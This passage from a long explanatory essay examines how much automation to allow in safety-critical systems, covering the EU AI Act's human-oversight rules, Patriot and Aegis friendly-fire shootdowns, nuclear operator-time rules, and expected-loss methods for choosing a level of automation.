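These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. An assistant at level 5 and a controller at level 7 can both comply, because the Act regulates how well people can supervise a machine but does not fix how much the machine may do.

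Lawmakers fixed this in only one case. When an AI system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the user may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border authorities may be exempted. No similar rule applies to electricity, which suits fast protection such as load shedding because it cannot wait for approval.

It is also unclear what "effective" oversight means when a system acts too fast for people to intervene. An operator can watch a controller restore power over a minute or two and press stop, and leaving the switches where they are is a reasonable safe state. If a learned system were to shed load, nobody could intervene in time, and stopping it halfway might be the most dangerous choice. People would have to oversee it beforehand, by testing it, setting its limits and deciding when to turn it on. The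 wording about context and proportion probably allows this, but no court has yet had to decide.

The duty on automation bias is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into a statute. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a paper on its legal implications, argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and so does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. It also identifies problems with enforcing a duty to make people aware of something. Context matters in the distribution network, for example, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the utility decides how many plans one operator has to review in a storm. Awareness may still help, judging by how rarely the clinicians in the trauma simulation switched to a wrong answer.

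### Medical devices take a separate route

AI in hospitals can be high-risk under a different part of the Act, which relies on existing product law. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require an independent body to assess the device before sale, as it generally does for ventilators and drug pumps. The Act relies on device law's judgement of how dangerous the device is and does not require a new one.

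The definition of AI matters as much in intensive care as on the grid. INTELLiVENT-ASV, PID pumps and a pump that followed a learned policy like the AI Clinician's could all kill a patient by giving the wrong treatment. The Act would cover the pump with the learned policy, but it probably doesn't cover the other two, because they follow rules that people wrote.

Manufacturers can add the AI risks to the risk and quality files that device law already requires, and the same independent body checks both, so they do not need two separate approvals. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where device law and other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching duties under the Act can be limited. Like the FDA's guidance in the United States, the Act's requirements for these devices do not set a maximum level of automation.

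### Postponed dates and military systems

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. That is a fair reason, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

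Many systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A grid controller launched in November 2027 could therefore still be sold new in 2035 without having to comply with Article 14. The exemption will probably end sooner for learned systems than for other equipment, because their providers tend to change them more often. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

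The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A camera system that guards a substation can be high-risk, but the Act does not cover one that selects targets for a missile, because other rules apply to weapons. If somebody also uses a military system for civilian purposes, the Act covers the civilian use.

### Old automation with the same power to harm

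Some stakeholders and researchers find the safety-component test too narrow even for AI. The Florence School of Regulation reports a concern that the test leaves out promising uses such as demand-side management (adjusting customers' consumption to suit the grid). Suppose an AI system schedules 300,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each to save their owners money. If it wrongly switches them all on or off at once, demand changes by 2,100 megawatts, about as much as all the pumps that Spain's relays disconnected during the blackout. Because the system's purpose is to save money, not to protect safety, only the failure route could make it high-risk.

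A broader criticism is that the test puts a system's technology and purpose before the harm it could cause. If an identical AI Act had been fully in force at the time, it would have imposed no requirements on the recloser at Kilmore East or the badly set protective devices in Spain. Yet a learned controller that replaced the recloser could be subject to a full set of duties, even if it were twice as safe. This gives utilities a reason to keep inferior equipment, and vendors a reason to describe their products as rule-based.

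Defenders of the Act can reply that other safety law covers the old devices. European grid rules, for example, already prescribe when load-shedding relays must act and which voltages generators must tolerate. According to the Omnibus, the high-risk requirements deal with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and complement product-safety law without duplicating it. An engineer can learn what a relay will do by testing it at every current it is likely to meet, but nobody can test a learned controller on every possible state of a grid, so the controller needs more documentation and closer supervision.

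This reply is convincing for simple relays, although the Spanish blackout showed that rules can go unenforced. Grid rules of this kind also set voltages and times, and contain little about whether an operator can understand or override the software.

The reply is weakest for complex hand-written software. A restoration program with an out-of-date map can surprise its operators as badly as a learned one. If such a program falls outside the definition of AI, a utility can let it close switches on its own without the human oversight that Article 14 requires for high-risk AI.

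## Air defence systems that can fire on their own

The EU's AI Act does not cover weapons, but some weapons could kill without a new human order long before lawmakers began to regulate AI. Air defence systems track incoming missiles and aircraft and shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 militaries use them. The American Patriot system launches guided missiles from the ground. Phalanx is a radar-controlled rapid-fire gun that defends warships at close range. People can choose how much each system does by itself.

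### From detection to firing

First, a radar detects an object and tracks its path. A computer classifies the object by its speed, height and direction. It also sends a radio query, and friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code, in an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed. The computer then ranks the threats and assigns a launcher or gun to each, and the last step is to fire.

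| Mode | What the machine does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Helps with aiming, for instance by correcting for the target's movement | Finds the target, aims and fires |
| Semi-automatic | Detects, classifies and assigns, but cannot fire without approval | Approves each engagement (level 5, in the loop) |
| Automatic | Carries out all four steps within preset limits | Can stop an engagement (level 6, on the loop) |

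Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. He says engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Once the automatic mode is on, the crew has few points at which it can influence an engagement.

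When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that were too fast for people to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode far too much after that war.

### How many seconds a crew has

A crew has to decide well before a missile arrives, because the interceptor also needs time to reach it:

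time to decide = (D − I) / m − I / s

Here D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, I is the distance at which the interceptor has to hit it, m is the missile's speed and s is the interceptor's average speed. The first term is the time the missile takes to reach the interception point, and the second is the interceptor's flight time.

A warship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 25 km away, because the curvature of the Earth hides it. Suppose the missile flies at 0.3 km a second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship's interceptor averages 0.8 km a second and has to hit it 5 km from the ship. The missile takes about 67 seconds to cover the 20 km to that point, and the interceptor takes about 6 seconds to reach it, so the crew has about 60 seconds to fire. The table uses round numbers for illustration, not the performance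 of particular weapons.

| Threat and defence | D (km) | m (km/s) | I (km) | s (km/s) | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile over the sea, ship's interceptor | 25 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.8 | 60 seconds |
| Supersonic missile over the sea, ship's interceptor | 25 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.8 | 16 seconds |
| Short-range ballistic missile, interceptor on land | 100 | 1.5 | 20 | 1.0 | 33 seconds |
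| Subsonic missile at close range, ship's gun | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10 seconds |

The system itself uses some of this time. Bode and Watts report that many short-range systems take around six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. If the gun in the last row takes that long, its crew has about four seconds to object. If five ballistic missiles arrive together, one operator handling them in turn has less than seven seconds for each. Hawley is sceptical of automation in general, but he accepts a high level of it against mass attacks like this.

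How long a crew needs to decide is harder to determine. In 2003 a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide before it shot down a British aircraft, and in 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes took nearly four minutes before he fired on an airliner. Both decisions were wrong, so even the 60 seconds in the first row may not be enough.

### A British Tornado and a US Navy jet

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer their identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen.

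The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the many contributory causes that the British inquiry found. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq might use, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery did not have the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace.

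The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting might have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. The inquiry also named "autonomous" operation as a cause, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, since the crew launched the missile.

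Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, a false track that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

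An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. An official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* did not explain why the batteries had wrongly identified the jet. CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, which suggests that the problem was not limited to two crews.

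Patriot also destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but one of them involved an F-16 that Patriot did not fire at. Hawley's count of two in 11, still nearly one in five, is a better measure of wrong shots.

### What changed after 2003

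After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval would often have come too late against a ballistic missile, but the batteries happened to face no more of them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held this authority.

The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But it did not lengthen the training much, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. The British recommendations were more modest and probably easier to carry out. They included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

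Ding cites a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The reviewers found that Patriot's friend-or-foe identification system had already performed poorly in training exercises, and they could not understand why nobody had fixed it. They recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if operators had information that the computer lacked, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had very little.

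### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system could automate much of an engagement, but the crew identified the target and decided to fire.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that Iran's military also used. It flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark after its captain decided not to fire.

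The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that the ship's recordings contradicted much of what the crew believed.

| | Ship's recordings at launch | Crew's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF code | One that airliners use | One associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

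The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until it was about 10 miles away, which gave his crew roughly another minute and a half. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. On a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, some of the crew correctly judged that it was an airliner.

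The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to a story they already believe. An early report of a military IFF code had led the crew to identify the aircraft as an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airport, because the IFF receiver's range setting did not follow the airliner unless an operator moved it by hand.

Ding puts more weight on the design of the system. The displays gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, partly for sensible reasons such as limited space on the screen.

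Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew, and given the old number to a distant American aircraft. Anyone who asked for the old number would then have seen the wrong aircraft's data. The recordings offer some support for this. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected the old number, which then belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner.

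The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the captain's mind, and recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

A fully automatic system might also have shot down the airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. An airliner that flew towards a warship in battle and did not respond to its warnings might have met badly chosen criteria, as the Tornado did 15 years later.

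### Why missiles are easier targets than people

Automatic modes spread because missiles became too fast for crews, but speed is not the only reason people accept them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that the damage an autonomous system could do depends on its task, its surroundings and how long a person would need to correct a failure. A person who has to approve each shot can stop a faulty weapon after the first mistake. Without that approval, the weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software could fail at the same time.

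The type of target matters most. A missile carries nobody and cannot surrender, and sensors can often identify it by its speed and path. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on things that sensors measure badly. A man with a rifle may be a soldier about to shoot, or a farmer guarding his animals. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

The same level of automation can be reasonable in some surroundings and reckless in others. Safeguard's designers expected only nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A ship's gun on the open sea has few objects nearby that it could hit by mistake, whereas Patriot operated among hundreds of friendly aircraft in 2003. Identifying combatants in a town would be much harder for an automated weapon.

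Limits on time and area also help. Phalanx stays on its ship and has a short range, and the crew can turn off the automatic mode when the danger has passed. A weapon that searches a district for hours may encounter people and situations that the commander could not have foreseen.

A machine can also become less accurate when it runs for a long time. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Ding explains that a timing error had grown while the battery's computer ran continuously, making its tracking less precise. Engineers had already developed a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

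A Patriot crew can't undo a hit and has only seconds to abort an interceptor in flight. Not firing can be just as irreversible, which is the main argument for automatic modes, as it was for the implanted defibrillator. A missile that gets through may sink a ship, which is worse than wasting money on an unneeded interceptor. Attacks on people are different, because the attacker can usually wait for better information or call off the attack.

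Supporters of autonomous attack can reply that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or tiredness, and a machine could wait longer before firing because it does not have to protect itself. Scharre accepts that people make deadly mistakes in war and sometimes commit atrocities. A machine might do better in some places, but there is little public evidence of how often it would mistake civilians for fighters in a real war. Governments are still negotiating over such weapons at the United Nations.

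### Autonomy in current wars

Recent fighting in the Red Sea provided new examples of both problems. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile from Yemen when it was about a mile, and probably five or six seconds, from the ship. In December of that year, the crew of the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with Aegis, mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down. People made the decision to fire, as they had on the Vincennes. Both airmen in the jet ejected and survived.

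In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves for the final seconds of an attack. The pilot picks a target on a video screen, and software keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link, which would stop many ordinary drones. But if the link is down, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into view.

Evidence of weapons that choose human targets by themselves is much weaker. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. The panel described the drone as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that it had killed anyone in that way.

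### Who answers for a mistaken shot

The responsibility gap is the worry that no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of the argument in 2007. He argued that if a weapon really makes its own choices, its programmers cannot foresee them and its commander cannot control them, so it seems unfair to blame either, and punishing the weapon would be pointless.

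With today's air defence systems, the more common problem is that crews are blamed for decisions they could hardly control. Bode and Watts examined several shootdowns, including Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020. They found that people often blamed human error, although the crews had very complex roles and little time. In their view, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around them and can question the system's output. The crew that fired on the Tornado lacked at least the second of these, through no fault of its own.

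One reply is that the commander who turns on automatic fire is accountable, because that is a human decision and the commander usually has more time for it than the crew has for a shot. Mark Roorda makes a related case in a chapter of *Autonomous Systems* (edited by Williams and Scharre), describing how NATO's targeting process requires people to settle legal and ethical questions before they use a weapon.

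This reply is convincing if the commander knew what the mode would do and was free to choose another. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case either did not know or forgot that his order would launch a missile, so it seems unfair to hold him alone responsible. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the young crews.

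People further from the battery had more time and often more information. Hawley set out the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper and urged caution about the automatic mode, but the Army kept using it. Ding also points to the contractors and procurement officials who decide the design years before a battle. He notes that the 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis.

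Keeping a human in the loop does not by itself ensure that anyone is held accountable. Everybody knew who had given the order to fire on Flight 655. Yet the investigators found no negligence, and the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no sailor or officer would face discipline. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

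Armed forces could narrow the gap by recording who selected the automatic mode, what evidence supported the choice and who had the authority to change it. They could also show the current mode on every screen where someone can order the system to fire. In April 2003, such a display might have been enough for the tactical director to understand what "ready" would do.

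## General rules for choosing a level of automation

Armed forces, hospitals and utilities have mostly chosen the level of automation for one machine at a time, often after an accident. Researchers and regulators have also published general rules, but only some of these would have led to sensible choices in the cases described so far.

### Matching decisions to loops

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, bases the level of automation on the characteristics of the decision. Keeping the human out of the loop suits quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context, as long as a wrong decision does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues need a human in or on the loop. People should make the decisions that require high transparency. Ivanov argues from economics, law and management theory, not experiments.

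The rule works for PG&E's planned shutoffs, which are complex and uncertain decisions made by people. It works badly for load-shedding relays. They seldom act and can do a lot of harm by acting wrongly, so Ivanov's conditions would keep people in the loop, but in Spain the frequency fell far too fast for anyone to approve each step. The rule needs an exception for decisions where waiting does more harm than a mistake.

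The condition about transparency is also doubtful. Anyone can look up the limit at which a relay trips, whereas people's reasons can be hard to reconstruct. The USS Vincennes's recordings correctly showed the airliner's altitude, which the crew misreported in their account.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four kinds of oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure. It is mainly about AI in robots and other physical systems, but its categories also cover most of the electricity cases.

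| Oversight | What the person does | Tasks that suit it, in their view | Do the cases agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing during normal operation | Routine operation, and stopping electrical failures that spread too fast for people | Yes, for load shedding |
| On the loop | Watches and can take over | Steady operation and predicting maintenance | Yes, for ventilator settings |
| In the loop | Approves each action | Restoring and reconfiguring a service | Only in part |
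| In command | Sets goals, limits and the point at which people take over | Crises and disaster recovery | Yes, but also in ordinary operation |

The main disagreement is about restoring power. Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to approve each action because an error may cause major harm. They are right when a crew is working on the line. But utilities in Boston and Chattanooga let software restore power without approval in the first minute after a fault, and waiting for an operator during a storm would have made little sense. Sharma and Pursiainen do allow a system to switch between modes, which suits a feeder better than any single mode.

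Their default for health care is a human in the loop. They have delivery robots, monitoring systems and surgical robots in mind, but in intensive care this default would rule out implanted defibrillators and make automatic drug pumps nearly pointless.

"Human in command" is the most useful of the four categories. It describes the clinician who sets a ventilator's targets and the PG&E staff who decide each day which lines get sensitive relay settings. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) also discuss it among other oversight models and propose a framework based on risk.

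Sharma and Pursiainen infer from recent international standards that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. This is hard to reconcile with their first category, which includes relays that act in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt. The safeguards for such devices have to be built into the design.

### Tools that are good but not good enough

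A growing number of specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have reluctantly adopted a stricter rule. With few exceptions, they would keep an algorithmic tool out of a high-stakes decision unless it is significantly better than people at making that decision.

Tools of intermediate reliability are dangerous because they make users complacent. They are right often enough that people stop checking them, but they still make enough errors for the lack of checking to matter. Training does little to reduce this complacency. An obviously unreliable tool is fairly safe because its users stay alert, and a nearly perfect one is safe because it hardly needs watching.

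A designer with a tool like that can wait for a better one or split up the decision, so that the machine alone handles the parts it does almost perfectly and the person concentrates on the rest. A weak tool can still be useful if it has information the person lacks, as long as the person keeps doing the whole job.

The trauma simulation fits this theory, since clinicians who knew that the AI made mistakes rarely followed its bad advice. Patriot also fits, because its computer handled ballistic missiles much better than a crew did but could not reliably tell a British Tornado from an anti-radiation missile. Under a rule requiring proof for each type of target, crews would have been allowed to use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles and told to distrust the computer when it identified an anti-radiation missile.

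Applied strictly, the rule would keep the automated ventilation system INTELLiVENT-ASV out of intensive care because it only roughly matched skilled staff, yet the ACTiVE trial found no clear harm. Errors in ventilator settings are usually small and easy to correct, so a machine does not have to be much better than a nurse to be acceptable. Whether a machine is better than people also depends on which people it is compared with. A semi-automatic defibrillator is far better than a bystander at reading a heart rhythm, but probably not better than a cardiologist.

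### The time rule in nuclear plants

The simplest general rule adds a safety margin to the time-to-act criterion. A designer can rely on a person only if:

time needed + margin < time available

Nuclear regulators have used this rule for decades to decide which safety actions must be automatic. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to manage without its operators for about 30 minutes after a fault. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops faster than that.

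ONR divides the response into stages. The clock starts at T1, when an alarm tells the operators that the plant needs a safety system. At Tp they have understood the problem and are ready to act. The designer may not count on them to act before T2, which is 30 minutes after the alarm or Tp, whichever is later. They finish at Tc, which has to come before T3, the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state:

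T2 = the later of (T1 + 30 minutes) and Tp

Tc = T2 + time to carry out the action

Tc < T3

In an invented example, operators need 12 minutes to understand a fault and four to start a pump, which must be running within 32 minutes of the alarm. They would probably finish after 16 minutes. But under the 30-minute rule, the designer has to assume that they finish after 34 minutes, which is too late, so the pump must start automatically.

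ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are stressed and many alarms are sounding at once. Designers must therefore install enough automatic equipment to get through the first 30 minutes, a figure that does not come from measuring how long operators need. Operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly while the plant still needs it. This is almost the opposite of the AI Act's requirement that people be able to override a high-risk system.

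ONR allows exceptions. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm only has to stop the crane, and can do that much faster. For actions elsewhere in the plant, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum, since somebody has to walk there.

American practice has been more detailed. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set criteria for which safety actions an operator may perform and which need an automatic system or a redesign. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes these criteria as simple timing requirements with conservative margins, for use in early design work.

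The 1994 edition gives operators more time for rarer events. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the 1994 figures, in which n is the number of separate controls the operator must use.

| Events per reactor per year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
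| One in a million to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

These times came from measurements in simulators and are meant to cover 95% of responses. Lee and colleagues, who work for a company that designs nuclear plants, think that a flat 30 minutes is too cautious. Their example is a break in a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor circuit. Korean safety analyses assumed that nobody would deal with it for 30 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which the Korean plants were based. The standard's figures would give 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common such a break is.

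The assumed delay matters because a longer one makes the calculated leak worse and may force the designer to automate. Lee and colleagues' argument is reasonable for common and simple faults. But ONR's flat rule has the advantage that a designer cannot avoid automation by making optimistic assumptions about how quickly operators will understand a fault.

The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions take. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls for a human-factors review if a plant replaces an automatic action with a manual one and the change could significantly affect safety.

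Outside nuclear power, the time rule gives the right answer for the Iberian blackout. Spanish operators could not have connected enough shunt reactors in the minute they had, so voltage control needed to be automatic. The rule is harder to apply to Ohio in 2003. Operators there had an hour and needed only minutes, so the rule would have allowed manual control, but their alarms had failed and they did not know they needed to act. The rule therefore works only if operators get a reliable signal, and ONR asks for a direct indication that a safety system is needed.

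The time rule shows when a person is too slow, but not when a person is the better choice. A nurse usually has time to correct a ventilator, but automation can still be worthwhile because the nurse has other patients. More time also does not guarantee a correct decision, as the captain of the Vincennes showed.

### Comparing expected losses

Another approach is to estimate how much harm each option would do on average. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose this for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method needs the probability of a failure, how often the person and the machine each miss one or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. A simpler version for choosing a level of automation is:

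expected loss = probability of error × harm from an error + harm from delay

Take software that restores power on a feeder. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Software alone | With an operator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dangerous error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harm from delay, per fault | $0 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss if an error costs $2 million | $2,000 | $6,000 |
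| Expected loss if an error costs $20 million | $20,000 | $15,000 |

In the case where an error is cheaper, the software should act alone. An operator would halve the number of errors, but the delay would cost more than the errors prevented. In the case where an error is more expensive, the operator should be involved despite the delay. The two options break even when an error costs $10 million (5,000 / 0.0005). Utilities follow the same pattern, letting software switch freely unless a crew is on the line, when an error would be much more costly.

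The calculation can also justify using a machine that is usually wrong. PG&E's arc-detection software caused 217 outages in 2025, of which 45 probably prevented an ignition. If every outage does the same harm, the software is worthwhile as long as the average prevented ignition would have done more than 4.8 times as much harm as an outage (217 / 45). That seems likely in dry grass and much less likely in the rain.

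The NRC did a calculation of this kind in 1982, when it considered making reactor owners automate more of their operators' safety actions. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency assumed that an automatic control would fail once in 10,000 demands. It assumed that a trained operator would fail once in 100 in the stressful period just after an accident, and once in 1,000 later on.

The staff estimated that automation would reduce the public's total radiation exposure by 7,800 man-rem (one man-rem is a dose of one rem to one person) over the remaining life of the plants. It would cost $72 million, or about $9,200 per man-rem. They gave the issue medium priority and warned that the result could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

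The staff may also have made an arithmetic mistake. They attributed 56,000 man-rem to operators' errors in the period just after an accident and assumed that half of the operators' actions in that period would be automated, which should remove nearly half of the 56,000. Their figure of 2,800 seems to come from multiplying again by 10%, the operators' share of all actions in that period. Without this step and a similar one for the later period, the total benefit would be almost five times as large. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem.

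### When the expected loss misleads

A one-in-a-million chance of $10 billion in harm has the same expected loss, $10,000, as a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1 million. Few people would treat them as equal, because a utility can recover from losing $1 million and learn from it. The smaller probability is also much harder to check. If a machine has worked n times without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Even if none of the 266 uses of restoration software in the federal study had been dangerous, that would show only that the error rate was below about 1.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million uses without an error.

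Errors that occur at many sites at once are another problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 100 feeders has a 1% chance of a dangerous error in a storm. On average one feeder will fail, whether operators or a program run them. The chance that all 100 fail together is practically zero if separate operators make the errors independently, but 1% if the same program runs all the feeders and the errors come from one shared bug.

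This matters if the harm grows faster than the number of failures. If losing one feeder costs $100,000 but losing all of them costs $100 million, because hospitals and telephones then fail too, the expected loss is about $100,000 with the operators and $1 million with the program. An engineer who estimated the cost of losing all the feeders by multiplying the cost of losing one by 100 would miss this difference. In Spain, generators that disconnected one after another did far more damage than the same number of unrelated failures would have.

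Sometimes nobody knows the probability. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI trained on past data handles ordinary variation well but struggles with failures that nobody imagined, and people under stress may not do much better. It is then more honest to calculate which probability would change the decision than to guess the real one. In the cheaper version of the feeder example, the software is the better choice if it makes fewer than three dangerous errors in 1,000 faults. Engineers may be confident that the error rate is below this limit without knowing it exactly.

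Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A common one is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is reasonable for a switch that could electrocute somebody, but it does not help with cardiac arrest, where the worst outcome is death whether or not the machine acts.

### What experiments say about level scales

All these rules assume that the level of automation has predictable effects on people. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

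Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation was correlated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of the situation as automation increased (−0.29). The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. They found no middle level of automation that avoided it.

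The effect was strongest when experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. In that comparison, the correlation between the level of automation and people's performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This supports the advice to keep people involved in decisions, but the figure apparently comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown.

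In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that nearly all the participants were students, who had learned a simple task in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. When Jamieson and Skraaning considered these four together with their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, the pattern disappeared. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the five experiments, worse in another and no different in three. The nuclear operators were more aware of the situation with more automation.

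They also say practitioners disagree about whether the levels are useful. The Society of Automotive Engineers adopted levels for driving automation, but several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and then dropped the policies, because pilots combine automatic functions in ways that do not fit an ordered scale. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anybody found the levels useful, nobody did.

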